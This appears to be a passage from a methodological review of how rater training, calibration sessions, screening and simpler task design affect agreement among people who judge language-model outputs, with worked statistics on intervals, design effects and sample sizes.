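Practice without feedback helped raters in McCusker and Hauenstein's experiment but not in the Czech experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Raters who score several performances see how much the performances vary, but reading more texts doesn't show them who wrote each one. Rating chatbot answers for clarity is more like scoring performances, which is a reason to include a practice round even when researchers have no correct scores to give them.

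Explanation is still useful. Raters can't apply a rubric they haven't read, and McCusker and Hauenstein's finding concerns what training content adds to a well-prepared control group. But the finding suggests that a trainer with half an hour should keep the introduction short and spend most of the time on practice items with feedback.

### Explaining each correction

Explanation may be more useful after a judgement than before it. In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) tested feedback given right after scoring, in two experiments with newly trained essay raters at ETS, an American testing organisation. On about a quarter of the essays they scored, some raters received a written explanation of the correct score and others received a structured form listing the essay's strengths and weaknesses. A control group got no feedback.

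Feedback made the raters more accurate. The structured form worked at least as well as the written explanation, and it suits projects with a rubric because a trainer can fill it in criterion by criterion. But both groups with feedback also got reasons, and no group saw only the correct score, so the experiments can't show how much the reasons added. The Czech readers improved without reasons, so part of the gain Attali found may have come from seeing the correct score alone.

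In interviews and surveys, raters often ask for more explanation than they get. The raters in *Examining the Perceived Effectiveness of Rater Feedback* found feedback useful when it was immediate, brief and specific about why a score was wrong, and less experienced raters wanted it more often. But what raters find useful doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The doctors' workshop, for example, increased their confidence but not their agreement.

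Longer courses provide little evidence about the separate effects of practice and explanation because they combine several methods. According to *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, earlier programmes for people who score students' writing lasted several days and mixed sample texts, comparisons with expert scores, discussions and videos. There is also little evidence on lasting effects. *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (2020), a study of essay raters, notes that most knowledge about rater training comes from experiments that emphasise short-term effects. This matters little for a rating project that lasts an afternoon, but a project that employs the same raters for months should repeat some feedback items along the way.

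### Where the correct answer comes from

Milička and colleagues knew which text a person had written, so a reader who disagreed with the feedback was wrong. Quality ratings have no known answer like this, so researchers who give feedback on them need another way to arrive at a defensible one.

Raters seldom receive feedback, mainly because experts usually have to prepare it. Attali's solution was to combine the judgements of other raters instead. The system picks some essays as feedback items, collects raters' scores and reasons during normal work, and shows a summary to everyone who scores the same essays later.

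Using the majority's verdict as feedback works if the raters are right on average, but it can also spread a shared mistake. The people who judged online profiles agreed slightly more than chance, with a kappa of 0.07, even though their accuracy was close to 50%. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that these raters relied on the same misleading cues. For instance, they tended to attribute profiles with grammatical errors to a machine, when such profiles were more likely to be written by a human. A trainee who received the majority's verdict as the correct answer would have learned this error.

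When the answer marked correct is only the researcher's preference, feedback teaches raters to predict the researcher. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like brief answers and half like friendly, longer ones, and the raters are divided in the same way. Two raters chosen at random will agree about half the time. If the researcher always marks the brief answer as correct, the raters will eventually all choose it and agree every time. Yet their choices will still match a randomly chosen user's only half the time, as they did before the training. The ratings will also no longer show that users are divided.

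In OpenAI's summary project, two researchers chose the same summary only 73% of the time. If a trainee made exactly the same choices as one researcher, the other would mark 27% of them wrong. Such corrections are confusing because the trainee can't tell a real mistake from a difference in taste.

A company that wants raters to apply its own preference consistently can accept this, but the scores then measure how well outputs follow the company's guidelines. The company would need separate evidence from users to claim that the scores measure what users find helpful.

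Many rubrics mix questions that have firm answers with questions that don't. Researchers can give right-or-wrong feedback on whether an answer contains a calculation error, leaves out a step or exceeds a word limit. They can create practice items by planting an error in a good answer. For tone or style, they could show raters the distribution of a panel's scores instead of a single correct score. A rater who gave 4 when the panel's scores ranged from 3 to 5 has no reason to change, but one who gave 1 has probably misunderstood the criterion.

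### Automated feedback

Software already delivers some of this feedback. Roit and colleagues used a program to find the differences between a trainee's work and an expert's, although a person still wrote the comments. An ETS patent, *Systems and methods for computer-based training of crowd-sourced raters*, describes individual sessions of about 30 minutes in which the computer immediately shows a rater whether each score was correct and why. Once the scores and reasons exist, training another rater this way costs little more than the rater's pay.

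A language model could also write the reasons, or comment on the explanation a trainee gives for a score. That would make detailed feedback affordable for small projects. It would be safest where the correct score already comes from people or from a known fact, and the model only has to put the reason into words. Even then, someone should check the practice items, because every trainee will see any mistaken explanation.

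The risk is greater if the model also determines which score is correct and the researchers then use the ratings to check a model judge. If the judge is the same model or a similar one, the raters may agree with it because they were trained to score as it does. The researchers could measure how much of the agreement came from the training by also comparing the judge with a second group of raters who never saw the model's feedback.

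## Do calibration sessions raise agreement among expert raters?

Experts who rate medical advice or work out why a model failed often have no answer key to learn from, but they can compare and discuss their scores in a calibration session. Two language model studies published in 2026 reported agreement before and after such a session. One compared seven raters with expert reference scores, the other compared two raters with each other, and both found more agreement afterwards. Neither study had a comparison group without the session, so the increases could have other causes. In the study with seven raters, most of the individual gains are also small enough to be due to chance.

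### Seven raters of mental-health advice

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* examined whether chatbots encourage people to rely on them instead of thinking for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote the rubric and agreed on the reference scores. Seven graduate students of clinical psychology then scored replies from five models on criteria such as how directive the reply was and whether its empathy fitted the user's message. After the first round, the students discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then scored a second round. Each student gave about 400 ratings per round.

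| Rater | Match with experts before | Match after | Change in points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 | −3.7 to +6.9 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 | −2.1 to +9.3 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 | −0.1 to +12.1 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 | −5.1 to +6.7 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 | +1.8 to +13.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 | +1.6 to +14.0 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 | −7.4 to +5.6 |

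The intervals come from the standard formula for the difference between two percentages. Rater 5 made 397 ratings before the workshop and 399 after it, so the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.708 × 0.292 / 397 + 0.786 × 0.214 / 399) = 0.060, or 6.0 points

By this calculation, only raters 5 and 6 improved by more than sampling noise would explain. Rater 3's improvement was slightly too small to meet that standard, and the changes for the other four raters were well within the noise.

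Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats all 400 ratings as independent. Each turn of a conversation produced 80 ratings, five for the user's message and 15 for each of the five replies. The 400 ratings in a round therefore came from only five turns, and one confusing message could throw off dozens of them. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by a *design effect*:

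design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same cluster. With 80 ratings per turn, a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1.79. The margin for rater 5 then grows by a factor of √1.79 to just over 8 points, more than the gain of 7.8. The data don't firmly establish an improvement for any single rater.

If the raters scored the same turns in both rounds, they could have remembered the answers from the workshop. The main text describes one shared set of 10 turns, but according to the appendix the two rounds used "different calibration sets". Two rounds of five turns make 10, which fits the appendix, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

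Another problem with using new turns is that the second five may have been easier. Six of the seven raters improved, and the average change was 3.8 points. But all seven scored the same turns, so an easier second set would have raised everyone's results at once. The improvement would be fairly convincing if each rater had scored different turns. The two largest gains went to raters who had started near the bottom, so regression to the mean may also have contributed.

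The team dropped rater 7, who matched the experts least often after the workshop and was the only rater whose agreement with them fell. Excluding this rater raises the average gain from 3.8 to 4.6 points, and the paper's summary uses the higher figure. Before the workshop, however, rater 7 had matched the experts slightly more often than rater 6. If the team had selected raters after the first round, it would have dropped rater 6, who then improved by 7.8 points.

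The appendix also contains a second, lower set of results for the final round. In this set, rater 1 matched the experts on 92.0% of 25 ratings of users' messages, 79.2% of 250 ratings of replies and 73.6% of 125 yes-or-no questions. That is 78.3% overall, compared with 82.8% in the table. For the other five raters whom the team kept, the same calculation gives results about 1.2 points below those in the table. A different rule for counting near misses might explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is as large as some of the gains.

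### Two raters of model failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why small language models make particular mistakes. For each mistake, they produced a heatmap showing how strongly each word of the prompt pushed the model towards the wrong output. Two raters judged whether the cause was visible in the heatmap, only in a more detailed graph of the model's internal steps, or in neither. If they could see a cause, they classified it as too little weight on a relevant word, too much on an irrelevant one, or both.

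The raters labelled a first batch separately, discussed the category definitions and the ambiguous cases, and labelled a second batch.

| Type of task the model failed | Agreement on where the cause was visible, before | After | Agreement on the type of cause, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.4% of 21 | – | 38.9% of 18 | – |
| Mathematics | 50.0% of 16 | – | 40.0% of 5 | – |
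| Programming | 47.4% of 19 | 88.2% of 34 | 58.3% of 12 | 83.3% of 24 |

Only the programming failures allow a like-for-like comparison. Agreement on where the cause was visible rose by 41 points (95% interval roughly 15 to 62), a change too large for sampling noise to explain easily. Agreement on the type of cause rose by 25 points, but the interval runs from about −5 to +53, so this rise could be chance.

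The second batch almost certainly contained new cases, because the two batches add up to 53, the number of programming failures that Tan and colleagues considered clean enough to analyse. The raters therefore weren't just repeating what they had agreed in the discussion.

Chance agreement is harder to rule out, because the published figures are plain percentages. In most programming failures, the heatmap alone was enough to identify the cause. If both raters put 85% of the second batch into that category, they would agree on at least 72% of cases even if they assigned the label at random at that rate. Agreement of 88% would then be much less impressive than it seems. A kappa for each batch would have shown whether this happened.

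The raters also appear to have been two of the paper's authors, so they may have reached an understanding of the categories that an outsider with the same definitions would not share. Because there was only one pair of raters, the result is weak evidence of how another pair would respond to a discussion, no matter how many failures the two label.

### High agreement after calibration

Other studies report only the agreement reached after calibration. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested VERA-MH, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. After training and calibration, six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.82.

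Without a figure for agreement before the calibration, nobody can tell how much it contributed. The clinicians also used a detailed 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. The form alone may have produced much of the agreement.

The team recalculated alpha after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha for all the conversations so far was 0.81, then 0.78, then 0.77. This suggests agreement stayed fairly stable, although each batch came from a different chatbot and some chatbots were harder to rate. Bentley and colleagues point out that the clinicians might have drifted further apart without the check-ins.

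Some serious disagreements also remained after calibration. In 63 of 229 disagreements between two clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other chose "high potential for harm", which was the most common combination. For a safety benchmark, this kind of conflict matters more than a difference between neighbouring categories, but the main alpha gives both the same weight.

Some raters reach similar agreement without a calibration session. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, the two authors who developed the rubric held a calibration session before the main scoring. The researchers then hired two outside raters through the online recruitment platform Prolific and gave them only worked examples and a comprehension check. Both pairs scored the same 191 responses.

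| Criterion (weighted kappa) | Authors, with a calibration session | Outside raters, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply advance the user's goal? | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Does it recognise the practical obstacles? | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Does comfort take the place of help? | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The outside raters agreed nearly as well as the authors, even though the authors knew the rubric far better. The comparison wasn't controlled and had only two people per group, but it shows that a clear rubric with good examples can produce high agreement without a meeting. An alpha of 0.77 after calibration is therefore weak evidence that the calibration was necessary.

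Small samples can make agreement look better than it is. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), two experts with more than 15 years of experience calibrated their standards for judging human and machine interpreters, then independently scored five human performances. Their intraclass correlation for language quality was 0.926, but the 95% interval ran from 0.27 to 0.99. Five performances are too few to confirm that two raters share a standard, though they can reveal a gross misunderstanding of the rubric.

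### Low agreement after calibration

The three raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* calibrated on five recorded conversations and then scored 209 recordings for eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from −0.15 to +0.08, which is about what chance would produce.

The paper attributes these values mainly to the recordings. Most were good, so the scores clustered near the top of the five-point scale, and this lack of variation lowers alpha. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the raters also differed in severity. One rater's average for speech clarity was 3.74 and another's was 4.85, and the gap for audio clarity was similar. A calibration session should reduce such differences.

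These figures show that a project can follow the usual procedure and still end up with raters who use the scale very differently. The session may have helped, since the raters might have been even further apart without it.

Longer preparation can also end in low agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) trained 24 linguistics students for a semester to recognise evaluative language. The students learned the theory, did homework and practised in pairs. Two of them then labelled each of 22 English TED talks, written by people rather than models. They decided whether each sentence expressed a feeling, a judgement of someone's behaviour or an assessment of a thing.

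Alpha for these categories ranged from about −0.04 to 0.54, depending on the category and the subject of the talk. The students had particular trouble with implied meanings. For example, one labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a thing, while the other labelled it as a judgement of behaviour. The guidelines didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied, and more practice with the same guidelines could not have settled that question.

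Imamovic and colleagues had no untrained group, so the semester may have raised agreement a great deal from a very low start. Most of the students were also labelling text in a foreign language, and the class had no time for each pair to discuss its disagreements after a round, which the researchers think would have helped. But they describe an earlier project by Read and Carroll (2012), in which two annotators applied the same theory to book reviews and discussed their disagreements halfway through. The annotators' agreement on the three categories was still only 0.52 to 0.59, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Discussion may not be enough when a sentence fits two categories.

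### Other reasons for higher agreement

Testing raters on new items after a discussion prevents them from repeating answers they remember. Repeating a test without discussing its answers partly solves the same problem. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), a benchmark of how policy texts change, had new raters label 30 pairs of texts before and after they studied 90 other pairs with explanations. After this training, two new raters reached a kappa of 0.519, about the same as the original raters had reached. The new raters could not have learned the test answers from the training pairs, but they might still do better the second time because they have already read the texts.

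Agreement can rise after a calibration session because the new items are easier or more varied than the old ones. In the voice-agent study, researchers had deliberately added faults such as noise or distortion to some of the 209 recordings. The average rank correlation between raters for audio clarity was 0.47 across all the recordings but 0.07 among the natural conversations alone, with the same raters and the same training. A team that calibrated on ordinary recordings and then measured agreement on a batch with obvious faults would see a large improvement that the session did not cause.

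The rubric may also improve between the two measurements. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed procedure for testing AI systems in companies, tells teams to revise the rubric whenever kappa is below 0.6. This is sensible if the aim is a usable rubric, but any later rise in agreement may then come from the new wording rather than from a calibration session.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) instead tested a finished set of written standards. Two experts who had not helped write the standards used them to label information sources, including about 150 held-out items. Alpha on those items was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 on a harder standard. This is good evidence that the written standards work for newcomers, but it doesn't measure the effect of training.

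Dropping weak raters also raises agreement, so a calibration study could report agreement both with and without the people it dropped. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives a similar comparison for its main result. A separate team managed the raters and could exclude someone for failed attention checks or low agreement with others, but not for any reason connected with the two measures under comparison. The team excluded one person, and the paper reports that restoring this person's 14 reviews would change the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

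A team that repeats calibration sessions until agreement reaches a target can mistake luck for improvement. Suppose two raters' true agreement rate stays at 70%. After each discussion they score 50 new items, and they stop once they agree on at least 76% of them. Their chance of reaching that threshold is 22% in any one round and 64% within four rounds.

A pass mark for individual raters has a similar weakness when the test is short. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters discussed five practice questions and had to match the experts' ratings at least 80% of the time to continue. If each question had one response to score, a rater who usually matches the experts 60% of the time would have a 34% chance of passing. A second attempt on new questions would raise this to 56%.

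Finally, raters may defer to one another. A junior clinician may accept a professor's score without being convinced by the reason, and the group will record this as agreement. AI graders can also converge on a score when they see each other's assessments. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT-5 graded students' oral exams separately, then revised their scores after receiving the others' assessments. All three gave the same score 29% of the time before the exchange and 74% afterwards. Gemini, the most lenient, lowered its average by 1.3 points out of 20, and Claude, the strictest, raised its average by 0.9.

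People may behave differently from language models, which don't feel social pressure, but the measurement problem is the same. Agreement has to be measured on new exams that graders score on their own, because scores they revise after seeing other people's can't show whether they would agree on the next exam.

### A fairer test of calibration

A controlled experiment could address all of these explanations. Researchers would finish and freeze the rubric, then randomly assign raters to a calibration session or a control session of the same length. Raters in the control group would read the same rubric and score the same practice items, but alone. Without this control session, the calibrated group might do better simply because it had spent more time on the task.

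Raters in both groups would then score the same random selection of new items without talking to each other. No rater would have discussed these items before, and an easier selection would help both groups equally. Independent scoring would also show whether raters still agree when they have no one to defer to.

The researchers would have to decide in advance how many sessions to hold and when to measure agreement. They would also need to include everyone they had assigned in the analysis, even people who performed badly. If they wanted to exclude weak raters in practice, they could apply the same rule to both groups and report that result separately.

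Freezing the rubric is a problem because much of the value of a discussion may come from finding what the rubric leaves unclear. A third group could receive no session, only a rubric revised to include the clarifications from earlier discussions. If this group did as well as the calibrated raters, later projects could use the revised rubric without holding a session.

The calibrated raters should meet in several small groups. In a single meeting, one persuasive person could sway everybody, and the experiment would test that meeting rather than calibration in general. Having several groups also lets researchers compare agreement within and between sessions. If raters agree only with people from their own session, each group has developed its own standard instead of learning the one in the rubric.

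A control group is worth including because raters can improve without training, as the doctors still waiting for their workshop did.

### How many raters the test would need

Suppose calibrated raters match the reference score 75% of the time and the control group 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of independent judgements in each is:

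n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.70, this gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 judgements per group.

But one rater's judgements aren't independent, since some people are consistently better than others. If each rater makes 50 judgements and the correlation within a rater is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 4,300 judgements, or 87 raters. Even a correlation of 0.05 means here that raters' true accuracy typically differs from the average by about 10 percentage points.

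Asking each rater to do more helps surprisingly little:

| Judgements per rater | Raters per group | Judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 122 | 2,440 |
| 50 | 87 | 4,350 |
| 100 | 75 | 7,500 |
| 200 | 69 | 13,800 |
| 400 | 66 | 26,400 |

Even with unlimited judgements per rater, each group would need at least 63 raters, because extra ratings measure each person more precisely but don't average out the differences between people.

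The number of raters needed depends heavily on the assumptions. The seven mental-health raters were more alike, with true differences of perhaps 4 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01. If the raters in the test were that similar and made 50 judgements each, it would need 38 per group. If calibration raised accuracy from 70% to 80% instead of 75%, 21 per group would be enough even with the higher correlation. Testing everyone before the sessions as well would reduce the numbers further, because the analysis could adjust for each rater's initial accuracy.

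The calculation applies to matches with a reference score, but measuring agreement between raters takes two people for each comparison. If the researchers put raters into fixed pairs and each pair behaved like one rater in the calculation, they would need 87 pairs per group, or 348 people in all. They would need more if raters from the same session tended to make the same mistakes.

Recruiting 174 qualified clinicians may be much harder than paying them. The expert panels above had between two and seven members. The mental-health project paid about $40 an hour for its main ratings, and each reply took about two and a half minutes. At those rates, 174 raters could score 50 replies each for around $14,000, plus the cost of the sessions.

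A small panel can improve on a before-and-after comparison with little extra work. The team could divide the items into two sets and have half the raters score set A before the session and set B after it, while the others do the reverse. This would keep an easier set from being mistaken for an improvement. The team could also choose at random which raters attend the session first, and have everyone score a round before the rest attend. Seven raters would be too few to detect a gain of 5 points, but researchers could combine the results of about 25 such panels, which would include as many people as the full experiment.

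## Is it training, selection or a simpler task that raises agreement?

A team can raise agreement without training its raters, either by hiring only people who already judge alike or by asking a question that leaves less room for disagreement. Many teams change the raters, the training and the task at the same time, then attribute the higher agreement to training.

### What a qualification test does

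A qualification test can teach the people who take it, and it removes those who fail. Suppose 100 candidates label 70% of items correctly before a tutorial. Forty of them pass the test that follows it, and those 40 then label 84% of new items correctly. The tutorial seems to have added 14 points. But if the same 40 people had already been right 78% of the time before it, the gain breaks down like this:

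84 − 70 = (78 − 70) + (84 − 78)

Eight points of the gain come from dropping the weaker candidates, and six come from improvement among those who stayed. Even six points may overstate the tutorial's effect on an average candidate, because the people who learned most from it are more likely to pass the test that follows. To calculate this split, researchers need scores from before the tutorial for every candidate, including those who later fail.

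Some tests select raters but do little to train them. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, tested 50 people and kept 16. To qualify, candidates had to label at least nine of ten pairs of responses correctly, and the pairs were chosen to be easy to tell apart. Someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance. A test like this can identify people who are paying attention, but not those who will agree on close calls. In the main task, the 16 raters agreed with one another about 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the type of instruction.

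### From 200 workers to eight

Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for crowd workers who could rate machine-written summaries consistently. They ran four rounds of 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Before selection started, all 200 read definitions of six criteria with good and bad examples, saw complete worked examples, and summarised the instructions in their own words.

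| Stage | Requirement | Workers left |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Over 1,000 approved tasks and at least 99% approval | 200 |
| Attention check | Follow a highlighted instruction to give particular answers | 138 |
| Qualification test | Rate summaries on six yes-or-no criteria with at most one mistake | 26 |
| Endurance task, started | Accept about an hour of further work | 19 |
| Endurance task, finished | Score 40 summaries from 1 to 10 | 12 |
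| Final task, finished | Compare 120 summaries with reference summaries | 8 |

The qualification stage isolates the effect of selection. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.25 across the four rounds when the researchers counted everyone, and 0.41 when they left out people who failed the attention check. The remaining workers' ratings were the same in both calculations.

Low pay may help explain why 62 people failed that check. Workers earned $1 for the qualification task, or $2 an hour according to the paper. The whole search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who finished the endurance task.

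In the final task, workers judged from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The eight who finished reached an alpha of 0.534. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to 276 workers who met the entry requirements but had not been through the earlier stages, and this group reached an alpha of 0.080.

The gap is very large, but the two groups differed in several ways. The eight had received the training, passed the test and shown that they would finish a long job. They also completed all 30 batches of the final task, whereas the others did two on average and so had little time to get used to the scale.

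Another comparison in the same study suggests that the training was not essential. The researchers gave the final task to workers from CloudResearch, a service that helps researchers find reliable crowd workers. Eight of these workers reached an alpha of 0.513 without going through the pipeline, though they read the instructions and examples for the final task, as everyone did.

The team also tried to raise agreement among the 276 workers by filtering their ratings afterwards. Keeping only the 25 people who had taken long enough to read the texts and finished at least three batches hardly changed alpha. The team also used MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of everyone's answers. Keeping the 19% of workers with the highest MACE scores raised alpha to 0.380. This figure overstates the method's benefit, because MACE gives higher scores to people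 who agree with others, and the team then measured agreement on the same ratings. A fair check would have the chosen workers rate new summaries.

### Agreement with experts

The workers who agreed with each other did not clearly agree with experts. On 50 questions sampled from the final task, the eight workers' median scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the experts', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation for the CloudResearch workers was 0.08.

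Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.61 to 0.65 for the first figure and conclude that the data are inconclusive. But a standard formula gives an interval that wide for about 10 observations. For 50 independent observations, it gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong correlation. Several of the 50 questions concerned the same news stories, so they were not fully independent, and the right interval is probably between the two.

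The experts were also an imperfect standard, with an alpha of 0.52 among themselves. Still, their scores were more than noise, because GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. The two groups of crowd workers also correlated significantly with each other. They seem to have read the task in a similar way that differed from the experts' reading, and neither the pipeline nor CloudResearch had screened out workers who read it that way.

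In the endurance task, the crowd workers agreed with each other more than specialists did, so selecting raters by agreement alone would have favored the workers. Three researchers in language generation scored the same 40 summaries for how well each captured the important information, and reached an alpha of 0.20. The 12 workers reached 0.40, or 0.45 without one person who had submitted most batches faster than anyone could read them.

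### Screening and training side by side

A much older experiment varied screening and training separately. In 2015, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert, in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, had crowd workers estimate the number of people in photographs, rate the sentiment of tweets, and find the word that didn't belong in a list. Each task offered five answers. Workers fell into five groups:

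- The control group received simple instructions.
- A baseline group also needed experience on the platform and 95% approval.
- A screened group had to answer four of five reading comprehension questions correctly.
- A trained group studied examples and rules for the task, then had to label eight of ten items correctly.
- The last group had to pass both the reading test and the training.

Mitra and colleagues ran each version with and without a bonus for matching the majority. Every combination had 40 workers per task, and each worker judged 50 items. Screening and training improved the answers, but the bonus made little difference once workers had passed a screening or training stage.

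The improvements were probably modest. The published chi-squared statistics (χ²), which measure how much the groups differed, set a limit on how far a group's accuracy typically was from the average of all ten:

typical difference ≤ ½ × √(χ² / number of judgements)

For matching the crowd's most common answer about photographs, this is ½ × √(345.73 / 20,000) = 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points.

| Largest possible typical difference, in points | Matching the crowd | Matching the reference answer |
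|---|---|---|
| People in photographs | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Word that doesn't belong | 3.4 | 2.8 |

With the photographs, the groups differed much more in agreement with other workers than in accuracy. A study that measured only agreement would have overstated the interventions' value.

The significance tests also treat each worker's 50 judgements as independent. If judgements by the same worker had a correlation of 0.05, the chi-squared value for matching the reference answers across all three tasks would fall from 149 to about 43, still far above the 17 needed for significance. For the photographs alone, the value would fall from 47 to about 14, so that result is less secure.

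The training condition also selected workers, because those who fell below its pass mark never rated anything, just like those who failed the reading test. People who disliked the extra work could also leave beforehand. The experiment supports using a tutorial with a test, but it can't show whether the tutorial would have helped if everyone had gone on to the main task.

In a second experiment, workers judged how credible tweets were. All of them had been screened and trained, and the researchers mainly varied the incentives. Paying workers for matching the majority produced the most agreement with the crowd, apparently because it taught them to predict each other's answers. The groups did not differ significantly in how well their answers matched those of three librarians.

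### OpenAI's unscreened labelers agreed more

Screening doesn't always raise agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' requests. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. They had passed a screening test that measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful outputs. They then went through onboarding, as OpenAI's raters had in 2020.

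OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers. They did not take the screening test and produced none of the training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3 of the time, compared with 72.6% ± 1.5 for the screened contractors. Even if the margins are single standard errors, the 4.7-point difference is about 2.4 times its own standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

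Screening itself may have lowered agreement, because people chosen for noticing how a response could offend different groups may have more reasons to disagree about it. But the two groups of raters may also have compared different outputs. Much of the training data compared responses from similar models, which are harder to rank than a good response and a poor one. A fair comparison would give both groups of raters the same pairs and the same onboarding.

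The second group ranked the models much as the first had. Ouyang and colleagues also split the screened contractors into five sets and trained reward models on four sets at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the remaining set 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the sets they were trained on. Training on a contractor's own choices therefore improved predictions by less than three percentage points.

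This is reassuring for comparisons with an obvious winner. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of cases, a gap that almost any group of careful raters would probably find. It is less reassuring for comparisons between two current models of nearly equal quality, where a small difference between rater groups could reverse their ranking.

Stiennon and colleagues had also gained nothing by excluding their weaker raters. Both findings come from early models, but they are a reason to check whether a stricter hiring test improves the final result before paying for one.

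### Experience in place of training

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five people read 300 English articles and judged whether each was AI-generated. Half were, by OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024. Nobody trained the five or told them which answers were right. They explained each judgment in a paragraph, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

Individually, the five were right between 79% and 96% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would get one or two of the 300 articles wrong, so voting explains much of the near-perfect result. For the last set of 60 articles, the model was instructed to avoid the clues the five had listed. One of the five missed every machine-written article in that set, but the other four outvoted that person.

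The researchers attribute the accuracy to experience with using language models for writing and editing. Four other people without this experience recognised 57% of machine articles and mistook about half of the human ones for machine writing. One of the four used language models every day, but not for writing. This might explain why the Czech readers who often used such models did no better than the rest, although one person is very weak evidence.

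The team had also selected the five for their accuracy. The first stood out in a pilot study with five people. The researchers then recruited ten more people who had a professional background in writing or editing and often used language models. Five of these passed a trial of five difficult articles, and four of those then judged at least 54 of 60 articles correctly.

Six of the ten people with the right experience were rejected. Some may have failed by chance, since a person who is right about 80% of such difficult articles has a 26% chance of failing a trial that requires four correct answers out of five. But the study doesn't show that frequent users in general are this good.

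The 300 articles include the 60 that the team used to choose its experts. The overlap hardly matters here, because the majority was wrong about only one of the other 240. A project that chooses its raters this way should still report their results on new items separately, because a person can score well on the selection test partly by luck.

Training might have made these experts even better. They relied on different clues, and only one noticed that models favour certain names, although about 63% of GPT-4o's articles included somebody called Emily or Sarah. The researchers suggest teaching each expert the clues that the others use. This would be a good test of training because the experts have already been selected, but it could also make their errors more alike, which would make a majority vote less helpful.

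### Asking for fewer decisions

Changing the task can raise agreement too. Machine translation has a well-documented example, in which researchers compared a detailed scheme with a simpler one.

The detailed scheme is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, or MQM. A rater highlights every error in a translation, assigns it a category (such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style) and a subcategory, and rates its severity. In a widely used version, a major error adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1. A translation with one serious mistranslation and one clumsy phrase therefore scores 6, and a perfect translation scores 0. Raters need to know both languages and the whole system of categories, so projects usually hire specialists with MQM training.

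In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving out the error categories. The rater marks each error as minor or major and then gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The rater can see all the marked errors while choosing the score.

Raters prepare with a short interactive tutorial of six practice translations. The instructions point out each error and give the score to enter, and raters can't continue until they have done every item correctly. Because the tutorial supplies the answers, it probably screens out almost no one. It teaches raters how to use the tool and gives them a few reference points on the scale.

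The researchers tested both schemes on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one person. Ten professionals with MQM experience used the detailed scheme. Eight bilingual speakers used the simpler one, and ten translators used it in a second run. Some raters repeated their work two months later.

| | Error Span Annotation | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, linear correlation of scores | 0.482 | 0.281 |
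| Different raters, rank correlation of scores | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| Same raters after two months, linear correlation | 0.403 | 0.189 |
| Same raters after two months, rank correlation | 0.149 | 0.207 |
| Typical time per passage | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |

Kocmi and colleagues calculated that the simpler task took 32% less time than MQM. It also had higher agreement on most measures, but the rank correlation between the same person's earlier and later scores was higher with MQM. This contradicts their statement that the simpler task did better throughout.

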